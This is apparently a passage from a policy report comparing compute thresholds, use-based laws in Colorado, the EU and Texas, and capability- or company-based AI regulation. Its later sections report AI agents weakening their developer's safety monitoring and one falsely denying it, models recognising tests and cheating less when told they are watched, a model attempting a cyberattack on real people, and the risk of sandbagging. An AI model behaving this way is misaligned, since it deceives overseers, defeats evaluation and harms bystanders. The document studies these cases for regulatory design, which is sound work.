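Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distilling or otherwise reusing an existing model can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. The EU's count excludes the compute used to train the existing model, so it doesn't offset this reduction.

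Followers can also save on research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the runs that produced released models made up about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. The shares were about 12 percent for Z.ai and 23 percent for MiniMax, both Chinese companies. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A company that already knows what works can skip some of this. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train MiniMax's own models. But Z.ai's final runs made up nearly as small a share as OpenAI's, which doesn't fit the theory that followers spend less on experiments, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

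A defender of thresholds would say that the parent model was probably above the threshold, so its developer should already have tested for the abilities that the small model inherits. Those tests would help a regulator anticipate what the small model can do, but would leave little time to prepare. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, at four months. Tests of the parent also don't cover the safeguards on the smaller model, which may belong to a different company.

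Training data can change what a model can do while hardly affecting the compute total. Hooker cites research showing that removing duplicates and pruning the data can make up for having fewer parameters. Leaving out dangerous material should reduce a model's abilities in that area. Suppose two developers train models of the same size on the same number of tokens, but one replaces everything about cyberattacks with other text. Both models would have the same compute total, but the one trained without the cyberattack material would probably be worse at hacking.

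Testing can reveal the effects of removing material from a model's training data, which a compute count doesn't measure. This supports the two-stage design that Heim and Koessler favor. But that design tests only models above the compute threshold, so a smaller model trained on unusually good data might never be tested.

### How many models will cross each threshold?

As computing gets cheaper, more developers can train models that reach any fixed number of operations. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will do so. They assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would put 30 to 40 percent of it into training models for release. They then divided that compute between large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute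 thresholds?* (2025) instead started from the largest training run and projected how many others would come near it.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

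Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 percent intervals, while Epoch's come from a cautious and an aggressive scenario. The two forecasts are reasonably consistent, but both rely on Epoch's database of notable models. Epoch counts a base model and its later versions as one, so a law that treated each version separately would cover more models.

When Kumar and Manning published in April 2025, there were about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Epoch's mid-2025 count above 10^25 was only slightly higher. In its middle scenario, Epoch forecast ten models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, but forecasts for that threshold are hard to check because few developers publish the necessary figures.

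The largest known training run has also barely grown since Grok-3 in February 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year over the long run, and at that rate the largest run would have reached roughly 6 × 10^27 by then. Either companies have trained much larger models without disclosing how much compute they used, or growth has slowed and the forecasts are too high.

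### Fixed, moving and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold, such as 10^25 operations, stays the same until someone changes the law. It gives developers certainty, but it covers more models every year. A moving threshold changes on a schedule or when an official updates it. A relative threshold depends on how much compute other developers have used. It might cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, or every model that was among the ten largest when it was released, which is how Epoch AI defines "frontier" in its database.

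Kumar and Manning expect a relative threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would make it much easier for a regulator to staff. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 operations, almost exactly Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. But developers often keep their compute totals secret, so a developer could not be sure whether it was covered. A regulator would have to collect the totals in confidence and announce the resulting threshold.

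Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If lawmakers want to watch models that might have abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise with the size of the largest training runs. If they believe that a certain level of ability is dangerous, the threshold should fall as better algorithms reach that level with less compute, because the ability doesn't become safer when larger models appear. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to drop to about 10^25 after two years to cover the same level of ability.

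Hyperdimensional described the same dilemma in 2024. If lawmakers raise the threshold, smaller developers soon reach the same abilities while staying below it, but if they leave it unchanged, it eventually covers much of the industry. The essay concluded that lawmakers should not use compute to trigger regulation of models, though it accepted reporting requirements for the largest training runs. That exception is close to what Heim and Koessler defend, so the two sides disagree mainly about what should happen when a model crosses the threshold.

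### Hooker's critique since 2024

Hooker concluded more broadly that compute thresholds, as governments had written them, were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer with a commercial interest in how governments regulate models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) made much the same case to policymakers.

Later models support Hooker's central argument. Hooker predicted that the link between compute and performance would keep shifting, partly because of gains made outside traditional training, as happened with GPT-5 and the reasoning models. Hooker also argued that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which scale, so no one could justify a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. GPT-4.5's small gains relative to its compute are consistent with that.

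Other objections have weakened. Hooker objected that no deployed model met the American threshold, but Grok-3 passed it seven months later. Hooker also found the rules unclear about what compute to count, including for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. The EU's 2025 guidelines clarified much of this by counting the compute that developers actually use and including later training. But they still count compute for each model separately, while many products combine several models or give one model access to search engines and other tools.

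Hooker expected that thresholds would not reduce risk, but this is still an open question. President Trump revoked the American reporting rule early, and the Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old.

Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and an index combining several measures of risk in place of compute alone. The percentile's weakness is that, unlike a multiple of the largest training run, it depends on how many small models people publish. If the law covered the top 1 percent and hobbyists raised the number of releases from 1,000 to 10,000, the number of covered models would rise from 10 to 100 with no change at the frontier. An index would have to draw partly on test results, so it would share the strengths and problems of capability thresholds.

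### What a law should count

Lawmakers can close some of the gaps by defining training compute more carefully. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, because they find that general performance improves measurably at about that point. They also recommend that regulators allow for the possibility that building a model from an existing one takes up to ten times less compute. A regulator could then treat a model distilled with 2 × 10^25 operations as equivalent to one trained with up to 2 × 10^26.

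Such adjustments make the rule fairer but more complicated. A developer would have to disclose which models it had learned from, and the multipliers are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments other researchers designed for different purposes.

Thresholds for particular fields are also hard to define. Hooker gives the example of Galactica, a model trained on scientific text that had some biological abilities but probably fell outside the 2023 executive order's category of models trained mainly on biological sequences. The protein model xTrimoPGLM used six times the order's compute threshold for biological models without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. A definition based on what a model can process would work better than one based on the largest share of its training data.

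### Missed models and unnecessary coverage

Better algorithms, reinforcement learning, extra inference and distillation affect the two kinds of error differently. They all produce capable models below the threshold, so they increase the number of dangerous models that a rule could miss. GPT-5, a leading model, probably falls below 10^26, although a highly capable model is not necessarily dangerous.

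Harmless models exceed the threshold for other reasons. A developer may use a lot of compute to train a model that turns out to be mediocre. The developer may also remove dangerous data or add safety training, neither of which lowers the compute count. Hooker notes that a model serving many languages needs more compute to perform as well in each one as a model serving fewer, so a single threshold can penalize developers who try to support more languages.

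A fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time because cheaper computing pushes more ordinary models over it, while better methods let a growing number of capable models stay under it. Raising the threshold reduces unnecessary coverage but misses more of the capable models, and lowering it does the reverse. Moving the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would almost certainly have covered GPT-5. On Kumar and Manning's middle estimates, it would also add 84 models by the end of 2028. The added burden would be modest if developers only had to file a notice and run some tests, but much larger if they faced annual audits and limits on release.

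## What happens when rules follow the use of AI instead?

A use-based law covers a system because of the decision it helps someone make, so cheaper computing and better training methods don't change who has to comply. For example, a program that ranks job applicants might use a model with 100 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens. Training it would take about 6 × 10^17 operations, which is less than a hundred-millionth of the American threshold of 10^26 and less than a hundred-thousandth of the EU's lower threshold of 10^23. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 17, 2024, would still have covered the program. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, calls it the country's first comprehensive state AI law.

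### One hiring tool under Colorado's 2024 act

Suppose a software company sells the program to a Denver warehouse operator with 200 employees. A thousand people apply for jobs there, the program scores them all, and a recruiter reads only the 210 highest-scoring applications.

The first step is to determine whether a system was "high-risk" and therefore covered by the act. A system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in one. A consequential decision was one with a significant effect on a person's access to education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on the terms they got. The ranking program would have been high-risk, since its score alone ruled out 790 people. A program that only booked interviews would not have been, even if it ran on one of the largest models in the world.

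The software company, as the developer, would have had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in outcome as well as deliberate bias. It would also have had to tell the warehouse operator what the program was for, what kinds of data had gone into it, how the company had tested it for bias, and where it worked badly. If the company found that the program had probably discriminated, it would have had 90 days to inform the attorney general and its customers.

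The warehouse operator, as the deployer, had the same duty of care and had to do most of the paperwork. It had to have a risk-management program and complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any major change to the software. The assessment had to describe the software's purpose, inputs, outputs and performance, the risk of discrimination, and what the company was doing about that risk.

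Suppose 400 of the applicants were women and 600 were men, and the program put forward 60 women and 150 men. It selected 15 percent of the women and 25 percent of the men, a ratio of 0.6. US employment lawyers have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The company would have had to look into the difference. A genuine requirement of the job may explain it, so the ratio alone doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. A rejected woman could not have discovered the pattern from her own case.

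Deployers would have had to tell applicants about the program before it affected the decision. Applicants rejected with its help would have received the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human where technically feasible. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could have skipped the risk program and the assessment if they didn't train the system on their own data, but they would still have had to provide the notices and appeals.

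Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Applicants could not sue under it, though older discrimination laws still protected them.

### Why Colorado replaced the act

In his signing statement, Polis objected that the bill regulated results regardless of intent, while discrimination laws generally targeted intentional conduct, and he asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. His description of existing law was too narrow, because federal employment law has covered some unintentional disparities since 1971. Businesses objected mainly to the cost. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in the state.

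The act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. In a special session in August 2025, legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and moved the date to June 30, 2026. According to Boudjalis's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, a working group set up by the governor then drafted a bill that replaced rules on how companies govern their systems with rules on disclosure. On April 27, while legislators were working on the replacement, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the old act (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Polis signed the new law on May 14. The 2024 act therefore never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

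The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It keeps most of what a rejected applicant would see but drops most of what companies had to do internally.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developer and deployer | Dropped; older discrimination laws still apply |
| Risk-management program | Deployer | Dropped |
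| Impact assessment | Deployer, every year | Dropped |
| Information about the system | Developer to deployer | Kept |
| Notice before the decision | Deployer | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a refusal | Deployer | Kept, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | Deployer | Kept |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

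Cost explains much of this pattern. Mondaq names the risk programs and annual assessments as two of the old law's most burdensome requirements, and both applied whether or not anyone had been harmed. The more detailed duties that survived apply only after a decision has gone against someone. They also resemble duties some companies already had, such as lenders, which must explain refusals under federal law. Colorado accepts the federal notice if it also contains what the state requires.

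Colorado's older discrimination law still applies to biased software, even though the state dropped the duty of care. If a rejected applicant sues under that law, the court must divide fault between developer and deployer according to what each did wrong. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or contracted for. Neither company can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discriminatory acts to the other. But an applicant has to suspect discrimination before suing, and the new law no longer requires anyone to calculate the ratio of 0.6.

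The law also has large exceptions. Holland & Knight (2026) points to accommodations for health-care organizations, insurers, lenders and schools that were missing or underdeveloped in the old act. Most of the new duties don't apply to a Colorado hospital's decisions about patients, but they do apply to its hiring.

The details of Colorado's rules are still in dispute. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists draft rules on August 11 and a hearing on October 26, and the law requires final rules by January 1. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations",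 which Crenshaw said gave businesses nothing concrete to plan around. EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer organizations jointly asked for stronger rules.

California will start applying its own rules on automated decisions on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California covers a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, and only if the business has about $28 million in revenue or handles a lot of personal data. Colorado covers a system if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. If the warehouse operator's recruiter read every application and used the scores only to help choose between them, the program would probably fall under Colorado's rules but not California's.

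### Europe's list of high-risk uses

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, the courts, and elections. The Act also classifies AI as high-risk in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The hiring program would be on the list, because the employment category includes software that filters job applications. The exception for systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks would not apply, because the program profiles people. Its developer would have to manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records, design the program so that people can oversee it, and confirm that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The employer would have to assign trained staff to oversee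 the program, keep its logs and tell applicants about it. These duties go well beyond those in Colorado's 2024 act, and most apply before anyone submits a résumé.

None of them applies yet. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III on August 2, 2026, but nine days before that date the European Union published a postponement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to December 2, 2027, for those uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The main reasons it gives are delays in producing the technical standards that companies would use to comply and in setting up the national authorities that would supervise them.

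The delay shows a practical drawback of regulating by use. A company can check its compute total against 10^25 without any further standard, but a duty to make a system accurate enough means little until someone defines "accurate enough" for each use, such as ranking applicants or grading exams.

Existing systems get even more time. A private employer's hiring program that is on the European market before December 2, 2027, stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if they don't change. National Law Review warns companies against reading the package as a general pause. The package also added a ban, which has applied since December 2, 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

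### Texas and the question of intent

Texas went furthest in the direction Polis had wanted. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA, took effect on January 1, 2026. An early version of the bill resembled Colorado's act, with rules for high-risk systems and impact assessments, but legislators replaced it with a short list of prohibited purposes. The act prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, or to encourage people to harm themselves, hurt others or commit crimes. It also bans systems built solely to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes. State and local agencies may not use AI for social scoring, and they must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

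Under TRAIGA, unequal results alone do not prove an intent to discriminate, so the warehouse operator's ratio of 0.6 would not break the law. An email showing that a manager chose the program because it screened out women would probably prove intent. The attorney general can demand a description of a system's purpose, data and known limitations, and must give companies 60 days to fix a violation. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a company could have fixed but didn't, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that can't be fixed.

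This approach places little burden on an honest company, which has no annual assessment to complete and breaks the ban only if it sets out to discriminate. But software is usually biased without anyone intending it. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The program had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men. Reuters reported no sign that the engineers wanted this result, so a law like Texas's would probably not have applied. Rejected applicants in Texas can still sue under federal employment law, which doesn't always require proof of intent, but they would first have to find out about the pattern.

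### Harm from small systems

The best argument for use-based rules is that simple systems have already done serious damage. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) gives the example of the Dutch tax agency, which used a risk-scoring algorithm to look for benefits fraud. The algorithm used details such as income and dual nationality, and needed only modest computing power. The agency wrongly pursued families for debts. Some parents lost custody of their children, and some people it had wrongly flagged killed themselves.

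Automated systems have also harmed people in the United States. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed after face-recognition software matched his driver's license photo to a blurry image from a store camera. Lowering a compute threshold enough to cover systems like these would make no sense, because the threshold would then also cover a great deal of ordinary software.

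Van der Geest also imagines a government using a small language model to screen asylum applications, where a mistake could deny someone protection. A mistake would hardly matter if the same office used that model to draft canteen menus, and only a rule based on use can distinguish the two cases.

These cases don't show that compute thresholds are useless, and van der Geest would keep compute as one measure alongside capability tests and impact assessments. The essay's stronger complaint is that thresholds draw attention to speculative disasters and away from people whom algorithms are hurting now. That is possible, but legislatures can address both kinds of harm. From January, California will have rules for automated decisions as well as its frontier law.

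### Models with no fixed use

A law based on use is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because the developer doesn't know what customers will do with it. Colorado exempts an ordinary chatbot if nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them.

Suppose a recruiter ignores those terms, pastes 50 résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best five. The chatbot's developer has no duties here, because it never offered the product for hiring. The employer's duties are less clear. The exception does not apply if "a person" intended the technology for a consequential decision. If that phrase includes the recruiter, the employer has to notify and inform applicants like any other deployer. If courts decide that it means only the people who sell the chatbot, the employer may owe the applicants nothing under this law.

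Defenders of use-based rules can reply that someone always chooses how a system is used, and that the law should hold that person or company responsible. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose takes on the developer's duties. Colorado's draft rules would extend obligations to midstream developers, according to Byte Back. That could help where a small company builds a hiring product on a large company's model, although the small company may know little about how the large one trained the model.

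Lawmakers can also write rules about foreseeable uses. The EU's new ban on sexual images covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers a general image generator, whatever the provider intended, if such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. This approach works well when the harmful output is easy to describe in advance, but it would be much harder to apply to a model that can help with thousands of tasks, a few of which turn out to be dangerous.

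### Harm before release

Some harm can happen before a model has any customers, and use-based rules do little to prevent it. Thieves who copy a model's weights from a developer's servers can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and they won't follow rules such as a requirement to notify consumers. Theft is already a crime, but criminal law doesn't require the developer to secure the weights. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to have protections against theft in place before training began, a duty that doesn't fit naturally in a law triggered by a hiring or lending decision.

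A developer's own AI agents can also cause trouble inside the company. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Later that month, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two more cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

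Colorado's law would not apply to the monitoring cases, because the agents weren't making decisions about anyone's job, loan or housing. The EU's high-risk rules would not apply either, since they cover listed uses, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. The monitoring cases show that an agent can interfere with safeguards while working for the company that built it, though they are not evidence of catastrophe.

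Rules based on use could also cover a company's internal work with AI. For example, a law could set conditions for giving an agent access to a company's security systems, whether or not the company sells the agent. That would cover the monitoring cases, but it would not protect weights stored unused on a server. The law would also need some measure of what an agent can do, to distinguish agents that could do real damage from harmless scripts.

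### Small deployers and paperwork

Far more companies use AI than train large models. Zweifel-Keegan points out that Colorado's new law covers nonprofits and has no exemption for small organizations, so a charity with six employees that buys hiring software has to comply. Supervision is also a problem, because the attorney general's department received little money to check employers, landlords, lenders and colleges across the state. For the law's first budget year, the legislature gave it $46,190, on the assumption that the extra work would take 0.4 of a full-time position.

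Supporters can reply that an applicant loses the same job whether the employer has six employees or 6,000. The remaining duties are also fairly light, since the charity can post its notice online, use information that the developer must supply, and usually fix a mistake within 60 days without a penalty. Crenshaw's complaint that the attorney general has not estimated the cost is reasonable, but the lack of an estimate weakens claims that the burden is heavy as well as claims that it is light.

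Moving more of the work to developers would help, since one company could test a program for all its customers. But bias depends partly on who applies. A program that favors people with forklift experience might produce a ratio of 0.6 at one warehouse and 0.95 at another, so the developer's tests can't fully replace checks by the employer.

Employers might not do such checks properly. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes a New York City law, passed in 2021, that bars employers from using automated hiring tools that haven't had an independent bias audit in the past year. The audit must calculate the same kind of ratio as in the warehouse example, and the employer must publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants.

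Those numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law, which covers only tools that largely replace human judgment or weigh heavily in the decision. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer that doesn't want to publish an unfavorable ratio can conclude that its recruiters still make the decisions, and outsiders can't easily check. Colorado could run into the same problem with its test of whether a program "materially influences" a decision. The state's draft rules include a presumption about when a program does so, which would make it harder for companies to exempt themselves, but the Chamber of Commerce wants to narrow that presumption.

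An assessment can also become a form that someone fills in once a year and nobody reads. Colorado's legislators reduced that risk by dropping assessments and relying on people to ask questions after a refusal. A request for human review is harder to satisfy with a form, because the law requires the reviewer to look at the underlying evidence, have the power to change the decision, and not simply defer to the program. This should help an applicant whose record contains a mistake, but it does much less for the 340 women in the warehouse example whom the program did not put forward, because their records may all be correct. Someone has to compare the results for everyone to find that pattern, as the assessments in the 2024 act were supposed to do.

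## Could measured capability or company size decide who is covered?

Training compute is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is, and a rule about hiring or lending doesn't apply to a model that could help someone build a weapon. In theory, a law could avoid both problems by basing coverage on tests of what a model can do or on the size of the company that builds it.

### Setting a capability threshold

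Whoever writes a capability threshold has to decide which ability is dangerous, how to test for it, what result is too high, and what the developer must do when a model reaches it. AI companies have so far made most of these decisions for themselves.

Anthropic uses two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic released Fable to the public with protections against misuse in biology and gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos, which has looser protections.

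"Meaningfully help" would be too vague for a law. A regulator could instead ask 100 untrained people to plan a harmless procedure that takes the same skills as a dangerous one, giving half of them the model and the other half only a search engine. If 20 of the 50 people with the model succeed, and 10 of the 50 without it, the measured increase in the success rate is 20 percentage points. The rule might require extra safeguards above 15 points. But with groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 37.5 points, so the trial would not show whether the model is over the limit. A larger trial would give a narrower range but take longer and cost more.

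Companies also revise their levels. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Early definitions were partly guesswork, so such changes can be justified, but a law would have to state who may make them.

### Compute, capability and risk

Capability tests do not measure risk, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. They argue that thresholds for compute, capability and risk serve different purposes and cannot replace one another.

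| Threshold | What it measures | What it is suited to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Which models deserve a closer look |
| Capability | Results of tests on the model | When a developer must add safeguards or pause |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | How much danger is acceptable, and so where to set the capability level |

Other industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk of killing an individual member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

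An AI regulator could start with a risk threshold and work back to a capability threshold. Suppose it decides that no AI model may add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. It then needs a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's abilities to the harm. If 20 people a year seriously attempt such an attack, the AI model may raise each person's chance of success by at most 1 in 200,000. The regulator would then look for the test score at which an AI model gives that much help.

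This limit depends on the assumption that 20 people will try, but nobody knows the real figure. If only two try, the limit becomes 1 in 20,000, which is ten times looser. Aviation regulators have decades of accident records to work from, while AI risk estimates are much cruder. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. It's hard to set a legal limit between two such imprecise ratings.

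Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. They add that companies tend to ask whether a capability could lead to disaster but neglect how likely that is, which can make a threshold too strict. However, a company that wants to release a model has a reason to underestimate the likelihood. Partly for that reason, it matters who sets the limit, and they consider regulators the most legitimate choice.

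### Late results and limited effort

A model can be tested only once it exists, so by the time results arrive, someone could already have stolen it or the company could be using it internally. Testing unfinished versions during training helps, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a model's abilities are hardest to determine at that stage.

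Results also depend on how hard the testers try. If a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of 50 on average, a tester who runs ten attempts has an 18 percent chance of seeing it succeed, while one who runs 200 has a 98 percent chance. Better tools, more inference compute or a more skillful prompt can also make the same model perform better. Testers can therefore prove that a model has an ability by seeing it succeed, but they may miss the ability if they stop too early.

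The nonprofit METR tests frontier models for signs that they could automate AI research. In June 2026 it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do without building harder ones (METR, 2026). METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

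For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access. It relied mainly on background information about earlier models and on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Outside tests like this are useful, but a law that imposed heavy duties based on the results would need testers with more time and better access.

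### Models that recognize tests

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported on December 2, 2026, that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also reported this figure.

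A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility, so Anthropic's own measure is closer to what a regulator would want to know. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and found that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, awareness of being tested had shaped something Mythos 5.2 chose to do, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

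A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating, and the model cheated 34 percent of the time. When a line at the start of the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

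These findings describe how models behave, but a capability threshold depends on what they can do. A model that recognizes a capability test would distort the result only if it then did worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. None of these figures shows that Mythos 5.2 did this. The findings are a more direct problem for rules that depend on a model's tendencies, such as a ban on releasing models that deceive their users.

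*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model believes that nothing is real. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. Good behavior deserves less trust, because a deceptive model that recognized the test could behave well until its release. For this reason, Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to be able to examine a model's internal workings.

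### Which models must be tested?

A capability threshold can't decide by itself whom a law covers, because someone first has to choose which models to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if the law leaves that choice to developers, developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring new duties. A company that never tested its model's abilities in biology would never reach the equivalent of CB-1.

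Mandatory testing would mostly remove that incentive, but regulators couldn't thoroughly test every model. A team that spent ten working days on each could test about 25 a year. That would be enough for the 14 to 16 new models a year that Kumar and Manning expect to use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, but not for every fine-tuned chatbot. Koessler and colleagues would use compute as the first filter. Heim and Koessler defend the same design, but Leonie Koessler co-wrote both papers, so the second recommendation adds little independent support.

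A quick automated test could serve as another filter. Developers might have to test smaller models on a standard set of questions about pathogens and cyberattacks, and only models with high scores would face a full evaluation. This could catch a small model trained on unusually dangerous data. But developers could train their models to do badly on a published set of questions, and someone would have to administer a secret set.

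### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a form of entity-based regulation, in which duties apply to a company as a whole. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Dean W. Ball had already argued against compute thresholds in the 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, and he wrote the paper with Ramakrishnan before joining the White House science office.

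One argument for a spending threshold is that compute no longer identifies the models that matter. The main example is o1-mini, a much smaller version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which the company released alongside o1 in September 2024. It beat many frontier models at math and programming, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A spending threshold would have covered it if OpenAI spent enough in total, whatever the model's size.

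They also argue that companies change more slowly than models. By their count, five to ten American firms were working at the frontier in 2025, and a legislator without technical training can keep track of which ones. A high spending threshold would exempt startups and let a regulator with few experts concentrate on a few firms.

American law already regulates some industries at the level of the company. Much of banking regulation, for example, applies to the institution, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, by contrast, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, since they keep changing their models and have to keep defending them against new attacks.

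Some of the risks they describe don't come from any single model:

- A foreign government steals a training method that the company failed to protect, and uses it to build powerful models of its own.
- An employee whom the company didn't vet properly sabotages its safety systems.
- Managers quietly abolish an internal body that was supposed to catch such problems.
- A company combines a capable agent that knows nothing about pathogens with a weaker model that does.

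The last case would be particularly hard for a capability threshold to handle, because each model could pass its own tests. An entity-based law could directly address problems inside a developer, such as when OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring.

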